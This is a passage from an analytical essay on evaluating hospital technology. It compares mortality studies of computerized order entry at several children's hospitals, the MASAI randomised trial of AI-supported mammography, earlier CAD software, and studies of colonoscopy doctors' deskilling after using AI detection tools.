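Seattle's children's hospital introduced the same software about a year later. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) studied everyone admitted to its intensive care unit and found a small fall in mortality that could easily have been chance. The study also compared actual deaths with the number expected from how ill the children were. That ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.77, but this change was not statistically significant either.

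Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital launched order entry in November 2007. The hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reports that Christopher Longhurst and colleagues examined nearly 100,000 discharges from the whole hospital and estimated 36 fewer deaths than expected in the 18 months after the launch. After adjustment, mortality fell by 20%, but the data were compatible with a fall of about 1% to 40%.

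| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 intensive care patients | 97,495 discharges of all kinds except obstetric |
| Time before launch | 13 months | 13 months | Almost 7 years |
| Time after launch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Mortality before | 2.80% (39 of 1,394) | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Mortality after | 6.57% (36 of 548) | 3.46% | 0.72% |

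All three hospitals bought their software from Cerner, but it was only loosely the same software. Longhurst told Today's Hospitalist, in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010), that a hospital receives basically a big database and has to set tens of thousands of preferences to suit its own work.

### Winter, sicker children and chance

The months after Pittsburgh's launch ran from November to March, when more children catch serious infections. Season could matter a great deal, because *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) lists airway problems and infections as the most common reasons for the transfers. But The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that the increase also appeared when Han's team compared matching five-month periods. That comparison accounts for the usual difference between winter and summer. It doesn't rule out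 an unusually bad winter, because the data began in October 2001 and included only one earlier winter.

The later children might also have been more seriously ill, though the published figures give little sign of this. About 107 transferred children arrived each month before the launch and about 110 after it. *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry (CPOE)*, a review of 20 studies by Prgomet, Li and colleagues, gives the number who went directly to intensive care, which was 57% of the total in both periods. The adjusted odds ratio of 3.28 is also higher than the unadjusted one of about 2.4, so the differences in illness that the researchers measured do not explain the rise, although unrecorded differences might. The higher adjusted ratio does not show that the later children were healthier, because odds ratios tend to grow after this kind of adjustment even when the two groups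 are alike.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because many hospitals were installing order entry and those with unremarkable results had less reason to publish. Even so, chance is a poor explanation given that the launch could plausibly have caused the deaths.

### Delays at the bedside

Many of the transferred children needed drugs within minutes. Joseph Carcillo, an intensive care doctor and one of Han's co-authors, told Relias Media (*Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*) that writing an order by hand took seconds, while an order for a child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. The record was locked while the pharmacist worked on an order, so the doctor could not add another. Nurses used to prepare urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed, but now they had to wait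 for the order to go through the system.

Staff could also no longer prepare orders while a child was on the way, because the software accepted orders only for patients the hospital had already registered. Once the child arrived, a nurse had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it. The Hospitalist adds that the hospital lacked working order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common conditions) and that the computers sometimes seemed to freeze.

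Treatment times are the best evidence that these delays were serious. Before the launch, staff generally gave antibiotics and other urgent drugs within the recommended time. Afterwards, fewer than half of the patients received critical antibiotics and infusions to support their circulation on time, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). The new routine is a much more obvious cause than a bad winter, which could have slowed treatment a little by making the unit busier, though the number of transfers hardly changed.

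At Pittsburgh, the software reduced harmful drug reactions, as intended, but more of the transferred children died. At Stanford, Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation in *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), harm from medication was already rare and did not change significantly. But urgent drugs reached patients about 20% faster, and he suspected that this had helped to reduce deaths. Judged only by medication errors, Pittsburgh's launch would have looked like a success and Stanford's would have shown little benefit.

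### What counts as part of the automation

*Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter responding to Han's team, listed five changes at Pittsburgh. Besides introducing order entry, the hospital had stopped accepting orders before a child arrived, moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, separated doctors from nurses while orders were being written, and changed people's roles across the hospital.

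A before and after study can't show how much each of these contributed, because it compares everything the hospital did before the launch with everything it did afterwards. This was the right comparison for Pittsburgh's managers, because they needed to know whether children were less safe under the arrangements they had introduced, even if the registration rule was to blame and not the software. Meta's missing email check belonged in the assessment of its recovery assistant for the same reason. But another hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know the effect of each part, since it could install order entry and keep its drug cabinets.

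The package should still include only changes that the hospital would not have made without the automation. Pittsburgh's registration rule clearly came with the software. The central pharmacy probably did too. The letter lists it as a separate change, but Carr and First say that order entry required it.

Stanford's result does even worse on this test. At about the same time as it introduced order entry, the hospital also introduced rapid response teams, adjusted its intensive care staffing and started a training programme for new nurses. The hospital could have done all of these with paper orders, so they belong in the counterfactual baseline, and crediting their benefits to the software makes it look too good. The patients also differed significantly in age, ethnicity and severity of illness between the two periods, according to HealthExec's *Study: CPOE may lower mortality rates*.

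Longhurst's team tried to account for such changes by using data from 42 similar hospitals to estimate how many deaths to expect. This is better than comparing Stanford only with its own past, and it makes the result harder to dismiss as a general improvement in medicine. But it can't remove the effect of a local improvement that happened at the same time as the launch. Longhurst stressed that the study had found a correlation and had not shown cause and effect.

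### Why Seattle doesn't refute Pittsburgh

The same software caused no rise in deaths at Seattle, but before the launch there, leaders from the two hospitals had worked out together what went wrong at Pittsburgh. Seattle's result therefore doesn't show that Pittsburgh's was a mistake. Del Beccaro and colleagues describe the changes that followed. Seattle used standard order sets to make ordering faster, kept a way to obtain emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Del Beccaro and colleagues regarded these lessons as essential to their success.

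Seattle therefore tested a repaired version of the process. Its result is good evidence against the claim that this software always increases mortality, but little evidence about whether Pittsburgh's launch did. Because Seattle had removed the delays, it should have seen no increase even if delays had killed children at Pittsburgh, and it would also have expected none if Pittsburgh had merely had an unlucky winter.

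Seattle also treated few children like those in the Pittsburgh study, since only 284 of its patients (11%) came from other hospitals. Their mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which implies 12 deaths among 125 children before the launch and 10 among 159 after it. With such small numbers, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 50%. This range rules out a doubling of mortality that lasted for all 13 months, but not one that lasted for three. In three months the unit would have admitted fewer than 40 transferred children, of whom three or four would have died at the old rate. The Seattle team also made a separate comparison using only the first five months, and again found a fall that was not significant.

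A study at Montefiore Medical Center in New York gives stronger evidence that a launch need not be dangerous. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* (Keene, Ashton and colleagues, 2007) compared two six-month periods before the launch with the six months immediately after it. Among children and newborns in intensive care, 29 of 917 (3.16%) died before the launch and 9 of 374 (2.41%) died after it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, and the upper end of its plausible range was 1.57, below the lower end of Pittsburgh's range. But Montefiore used another company's software and had prepared each unit carefully, so this result doesn't contradict Pittsburgh's either.

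Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts about the Pittsburgh and Seattle papers and concluded that the two were "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable". That is right about the statistics, but Seattle's process is still a good candidate for the best practicable alternative that Pittsburgh could have used, since it used the same software and included an emergency route for drugs.

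Pittsburgh has some excuse for not using it, because it was trying to be one of the first children's hospitals to enter every order by computer and had few others to learn from. But keeping the drug cabinet available for emergencies required no new technology. Carcillo thought administrators would object that if doctors needed a way around the system, the hospital shouldn't have it at all. Seattle allowed a workaround anyway. Stanford went further and kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for the first six months, because it couldn't register the babies fast enough, the same problem Pittsburgh had.

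Some blame the deaths at Pittsburgh partly on the speed of the rollout. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a commentary, criticized the "blistering" six-day rollout and the timing of the training, three months earlier. Stanford also switched over all at once, but first it spent 18 months planning and ran the software alongside the paper process to see whether it worked with real patients. Poor preparation therefore seems a better explanation than speed alone.

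### Switching one ward at a time

Pittsburgh could have learned more by moving its wards to order entry at different times. The wards still using paper would then have been a concurrent control, treating patients during the same winter. Randomising the sequence would have made this a *stepped-wedge trial* and prevented the hospital from choosing its best-prepared wards to go first. Such a trial is easier to run than one that randomises individual patients, because staff on a ward don't have to use two ordering systems at once.

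Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, ran a trial of prescribing software at an Australian children's hospital. They divided the hospital into eight groups of wards, chose at random when each would start using the software, and checked 35,260 drug orders for errors. In the first 70 days of use, the overall error rate hardly changed, but errors that could have harmed a patient rose by 62%.

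The trial also shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. The table gives errors per 100 orders, and compares the raw change with the change after Westbrook's team adjusted for calendar time, the children's ages, and differences between wards and patients.

| Errors per 100 orders | Paper | First 70 days of software | Raw change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prescribing errors | 14.52 | 17.58 | +21% | +5% (not significant) |
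| Potentially harmful errors | 3.66 | 4.85 | +33% | +62% |

The raw figures overstate the overall rise in errors and understate the rise in the more dangerous ones. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the adjustments from the raw figures.

A year after the launch, the overall error rate was 36% lower than with paper prescribing, while potentially harmful errors had returned to about their old level. These later results are less certain because every ward had switched by then, leaving no control group. The one-year comparison is therefore another before-and-after study.

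Staggering the launch may itself have caused some errors at the Australian hospital, where staff told the researchers that working with a mixture of paper and computer records was a problem. A staggered launch also can't quickly reveal a change in deaths. A trial divided equally between paper and software would have needed about 1,000 transferred children, or nine months of admissions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase as large as Pittsburgh's, even without allowing for differences between wards. Treatment times would have given a much earlier warning. If more than half of the patients on computerised wards were getting critical drugs late, the hospital could have seen this within weeks and delayed the launch on the remaining wards.

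Colpaert, Claus and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors*, also used a concurrent control, comparing a computerised unit with a paper-based one in the same Belgian intensive care department. Serious prescribing errors affected 1.8% of orders in the computerised unit and 4.9% in the paper-based one. Both units were operating at the same time, so season can't explain the gap, but differences between their staff or patients might.

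### Harm that lasts a few months

Critics often say the Pittsburgh study stopped too soon. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a study of an emergency department, argues that five months was too short for doctors to adapt. Some evidence supports this. Longhurst, who later gave a talk with one of Pittsburgh's doctors, said that the whole increase came in the first three months, and Healthcare Innovation reports that the hospital found the causes and reversed the increase. If mortality was back to normal by the fourth month, about 30 of the 36 deaths came in the first three months, or about ten a month instead of the usual three.

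A longer study would have given a better estimate of how safe the system was once people were used to it. But it would also have made the early deaths harder to see by averaging them with the later months, which had fewer deaths. Hospitals should therefore report the early and later periods separately.

A temporary rise in deaths could be worth accepting if the system later saved enough lives. Pittsburgh had about 21 more deaths than it would have had at its old rate. Stanford estimated that it had two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges. At that rate, making up for 21 deaths would take about 10,000 discharges, or about 11 months at Stanford. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the software caused both the rise at Pittsburgh and the fall at Stanford. It also depends on comparing a bad launch with staying on paper forever. If the comparison is with a careful launch,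 the later benefits don't justify the early deaths, because a hospital could have had those benefits without them.

### What later reviews concluded

Later research has mostly favoured order entry. Prgomet and colleagues combined studies of commercial systems in intensive care and found that prescribing errors fell by 85% and deaths in intensive care by 12%. The figure for deaths excludes the Pittsburgh study because Han's team counted deaths anywhere in the hospital. Prgomet's team grouped it with three other studies, and the four together showed no significant change. The four studies of children that counted deaths in intensive care, including those from Seattle and Stanford, showed no significant change either. The reviewers rated none of their 20 studies as strong.

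*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) covers 54 studies of electronic records, many of which included order entry. On average, the odds of death were 6% lower with electronic records. Only two studies found an increase in deaths, and one of them was Pittsburgh's. More mature systems generally had better results, which fits the idea that systems are most dangerous when first launched.

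These averages are probably a fair guide to what a hospital can expect from a well-run system today, but they are weaker evidence about the software's own effect. Only six of the 54 studies used randomisation, and most of the rest relied on old records or compared one period with another. Combining many such studies reduces the effect of chance, but not of a mistake they all share. If hospital care was improving anyway, some of that improvement would tend to appear as an effect of the computers in every before-and-after study. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* used other hospitals as controls for 17 that changed their record systems, and found no link between the change and mortality in the following 30 days. But those 17 hospitals were replacing one computer system with another, so their baseline was already electronic.

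## AI in breast cancer screening: a randomised comparison

Researchers in southwest Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening with a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). This gave them better evidence than most hospitals that introduced prescribing software, which could only compare one period with another. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray), as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

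The AI-supported process found more cancers with 44% less reading. The trial also showed that it was not much worse than two radiologists at avoiding missed cancers, but the trial was too small to tell whether it was better.

### How the score divided the work

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and the results for the first 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to a group. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave it a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to recall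 the woman for more tests.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 (1 in about 5,000) |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 (1 in 212) |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 (1 in 14) |

The second radiologist therefore looked at about 7% of the mammograms. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, compared with 83,231 in the control group.

The low number of cancers in the top row doesn't prove that these women were healthy. Only one radiologist had looked at their mammograms, and that radiologist knew the score was low. The researchers had to wait to find out whether the process had missed cancers.

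### Cancers that appear between screenings

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because the number of cancers found at screening is hard to interpret. A higher number could mean that the AI helped radiologists find dangerous tumours earlier, or that they found more tumours that would never have caused trouble, which is called *overdiagnosis*. Nobody can learn what a tumour would have done once a surgeon has removed it, which is a form of the selective labels problem.

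Interval cancers are less ambiguous, since many are found because the woman has symptoms. They also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". It is still a surrogate, though, and Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

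Some interval cancers are not reading mistakes, because the tumour grew quickly after a mammogram that was truly clear. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed, another 10 had shown subtle but significant signs, and 19 had not been visible. If that sample is typical, better reading could prevent at most about 40% of interval cancers, so even a modest fall in the total would be a considerable improvement.

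### The 2026 results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results, and Sánchez gives the number of cancers found at screening. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
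|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of types other than luminal A | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |

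Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for further tests. Luminal A tumours are usually the least aggressive kind, so fewer of the other types would be an improvement.

### Non-inferior does not mean better

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial. Researchers use this design when a new process has some other advantage, such as saving work, and they want to check that it isn't unacceptably worse than the old one. They set a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they would accept. The new process passes if the confidence interval rules out a worsening larger than that margin.

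The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported process narrowly passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. It would have failed on the same data with a margin of 15%.

The trial would have shown that the AI-supported process was better only if the whole interval had been below 1. The interval extends above 1, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, says that the AI "reduced interval cancers", but also quotes Gommers and colleagues' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the AI does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

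The differences in tumour type are encouraging, but they aren't conclusive either. Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive, and chance alone would produce each of these gaps at least one time in ten. They also aren't three separate pieces of evidence, because a large, aggressive tumour counts in all three rows.

Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by considering interval cancers together with the amount of reading. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, while radiologists would do about 92,000 fewer readings. They did not measure the time saved, but at their assumed speed of 50 readings an hour, it comes to about a year's work for one radiologist. Thirty-five more women with missed or late diagnoses seems a lot of harm to accept for that saving.

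In the trial's defence, the margin is only the increase in interval cancers that the data had to rule out. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval of 70 fewer to 28 more. A smaller margin would have required a much larger trial. But a screening programme shouldn't apply the same margin to every software update, because small losses add up.

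### Sixty-five more cancers

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. It therefore doesn't provide the proof of superiority that was missing from the interval cancer results. The published rates imply the following approximate numbers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
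| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. To account for the rest, the control group must have had tumours that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up. A later screening would have found some of these, and finding them earlier may have helped, but others might never have been detected.

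If all 65 cancers were harmless, the AI group's sensitivity for dangerous cancers would be about 77%, and more than half of the apparent gain would disappear. If all 65 were dangerous and caught early, the gain would be real, and the interval cancer count would understate it.

Among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists in the AI group found 41 more cancers than those in the control group, and 22 of these were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a concern, because low-grade in situ cancers may never become dangerous. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, noted that by the end of the trial most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it took as a sign of real benefit. That seems the more likely interpretation,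 though some small invasive tumours also grow too slowly to cause harm.

Later screening rounds should help to show whether the AI found tumours earlier or overdiagnosed them. If it found them earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time, and the control group's total should catch up. If the gap in totals remains, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

### What randomisation fixed

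Unlike Pittsburgh's children's hospital, the trial had a concurrent control group. Both groups had their mammograms in the same months, on the same type of machine, and the same team of 16 radiologists read them. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to choose which group's images to read. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

By contrast, the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women, but radiologists chose when to use the AI. The results show how the software performs in ordinary use, but a selection effect could bias them, because radiologists may have used the AI for different kinds of images from those they read without it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

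A tumour can't move to the group with the weaker check, as thieves can when a help desk is divided between two checks. One group may still have influenced the other, because radiologists who learned from the AI's marks could have become better at reading mammograms without them. That would make the AI look less useful than it is.

Although the trial was randomised, the radiologists knew when they were using the AI and when they were the only reader. They also knew that researchers would check the results. They may therefore have been more careful than they would be after five years of routine use. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once researchers have declared it safe, and their unaided skill might also decline.

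The trial also can't separate the effects of each part of the new process, because it changed the number of readers and also gave them both a score and marks on the images. No group had one radiologist without AI, so the trial did not measure how much the second reader contributed. An older meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The AI-supported process found 1.4 more per 1,000 than double reading, so the software seems to have more than made up for the loss of the second reader.

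MASAI also had no group in which every mammogram was read by two radiologists *and* AI. That might have found still more cancers, and it could plausibly be the best practicable alternative if a health service can afford it. The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* used AI in roughly this way. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, a panel of senior readers looked at her mammogram again. This extra check can find cancers that double reading missed and can't cause the readers to miss any, but it adds work, unlike MASAI's process.

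### The older software in American clinics

American clinics adopted an earlier generation of mammography software on much weaker evidence. *Computer-aided detection*, or CAD, marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that clinics used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

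*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* notes that in early tests on sets of images with an unusually high share of cancers, the software alone consistently found more cancers than radiologists did. But in 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton found that CAD had not improved accuracy at the clinics that used it. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, by contrast, describes a 2008 study in which CAD helped a single reader find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls.

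Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. With or without CAD, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. Radiologists with CAD found slightly more in situ cancers, but no more invasive ones. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

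The earlier tests had measured whether the software could mark a known cancer. Patients needed to know whether radiologists would find more cancers with the software than without it, which depends on what radiologists do with the marks. Lehman and colleagues take the most optimistic estimate, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. In 1,000 women, it would then help find one extra cancer and produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. To find that cancer, the radiologist has to act on one mark and dismiss thousands of others. In a test set full of cancers, a much larger share of the marks is correct.

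CAD may even have caused radiologists to miss some cancers. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Radiologists might pay less attention to areas the software leaves unmarked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Their study was also not randomised, and the same radiologist may have seen different kinds of patients at clinics with and without CAD. The study is much better evidence that CAD brought no large benefit than that it did harm.

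MASAI compared complete screening processes in ordinary patients, which avoided the mistake of testing the software alone. The newer software showed marks only on the roughly 30% of mammograms with the highest scores, so radiologists had far fewer false marks to dismiss.

### Countries with one reader, or none

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Wendie Berg and Amy Patel, two American radiologists, both raised this difference in interviews for *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026). An American clinic has no second reader to remove, so it would not get the 44% saving and would instead add a cost in the hope of finding more cancers. MASAI makes that hope reasonable, but it did not compare AI-supported reading with reading by one radiologist alone.

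American radiologists also recall far more women. Lehman and colleagues' figures imply about 85 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with about 15 in MASAI. A radiologist who already recalls women at the slightest suspicion may gain less from a program that points out suspicious areas. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that most of the Swedish radiologists were experienced, and that the trial covered only one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

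The countries' sensitivity figures are not directly comparable because they use different follow-up periods. The American figure of about 87% counts cancers that appeared within a year, while the Swedish 74% counts those that appeared within about two. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software on British mammograms, the first reader's sensitivity was only 43.7% over 39 months of follow-up. Longer follow-up lowers the figure because it includes more cancers that screening did not find, some of which nobody could have seen at the time.

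The British study also used an easier baseline than MASAI did. Google's software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, well above the first reader's, but British screening doesn't rely on the first reader alone, and software that beats one radiologist can still do worse than two. When the researchers tried the software at 12 sites, they had to reset the score at which it recommended a recall because the new images differed from the earlier ones. A hospital that copied MASAI's process might have to do the same.

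The American PRISM trial, which is still enrolling, should provide the comparison that US clinics need. According to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), it uses Transpara, the product used in MASAI, and the disappointing history of CAD was one reason for running it. The registry entry, Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, describes a plan to randomise 400,000 mammograms to be read by a radiologist with AI or a radiologist alone. Women who return in the second year will be randomised again, which makes it harder to tell whether extra cancers found in one year mean fewer in the next.

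The Spanish trial AITIC went further than MASAI by having software alone read the lowest-risk mammograms. cancer.fr (2026) reports that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the process failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. Since recalls and cancers found rose by almost the same proportion, a recalled woman was about as likely to have cancer as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a health service weighs each extra cancer found against recalling several more women who don't have cancer.

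MASAI's comparison is even less relevant to a country with no screening programme, because both of its groups were screened. If the main shortage is of radiologists, halving the reading could make a programme possible, and the benefit might be much greater than anything the trial measured. But the harms would also be greater. The AI-supported process caused no more false alarms than double reading and found at most a few dozen more harmless tumours. If the alternative is no screening, the harms include all of the false alarms, about 800 among the 53,000 women in the AI group, and every harmless tumour that the process leads doctors to treat.

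## AI in colonoscopy: whether doctors get worse without it

In the Swedish breast screening trial, the same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. If using AI had made them worse at reading alone, they would have missed cancers in the control group that they would once have found, and the AI would have looked better than it was. The trial did not test for this effect, but researchers have looked for it in colonoscopy. A Polish study found that experienced doctors detected fewer growths without AI after they had begun using it than before. A Norwegian trial found no significant change, but it could not rule out a moderate decline, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

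### Counting adenomas

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can become cancerous, and the doctor usually removes them. Doctors overlook about a quarter of adenomas, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025). Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

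The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Spadaccini and colleagues report that European and American societies set a minimum of 25%, and that rates among 136 American specialists ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer. In 44 randomised trials, AI software raised the average rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

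Those trials compared examinations with the software against examinations without it. This is normally a sound concurrent control, but it can fail if the same doctors do both. A doctor who gets used to the software's boxes may search less carefully without them. If so, the software has changed the baseline, and examinations done without it no longer show what would have happened if the clinic had never bought it.

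### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software turned on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the change with those in the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic while doctors learned the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

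| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

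The third row shows how much the baseline matters. The software seems to have raised detection by about 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but detection with the software was about 3 points lower than at the same clinics before it arrived. Neither of these smaller gaps is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the benefit in many earlier trials may partly reflect control groups whose doctors had become worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can say so without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had used AI.

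Zhou also notes that it is unclear from the paper whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. If staff had scheduled patients who were likely to have adenomas on days with AI, the detection rate without AI would have fallen even if doctors had lost no skill. But this would only move patients between the two later groups, whose combined detection rate was 24.0%, well below the earlier 28.4%, even though half of the examinations used AI. So either the doctors or the patients as a whole had changed.

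The patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have been at lower risk, and the clinics recorded no reason for 37% of the unaided examinations. The doctors may also have hurried. A doctor who withdraws the camera faster sees less, and the study had no data on withdrawal times.

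The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients explain little of the fall in the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so age alone could explain the fall only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 percentage points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also had more men, which should have raised the rate.

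The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the overall decline in detection. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The doctors' sex is probably incidental. Detection also fell most at the clinics that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why the best clinics fell most, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the average across all four clinics.

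If the effect is real, forgetting probably doesn't explain it, since these doctors had practised for 27.6 years on average and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń's team suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Attention can lapse and recover quickly, so it matters whether researchers test doctors while they are still using the software or after it has been removed.

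### Before, during and after in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors after the AI software was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in a fixed order: without the software, then with it, then without it again. Seven doctors were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

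| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
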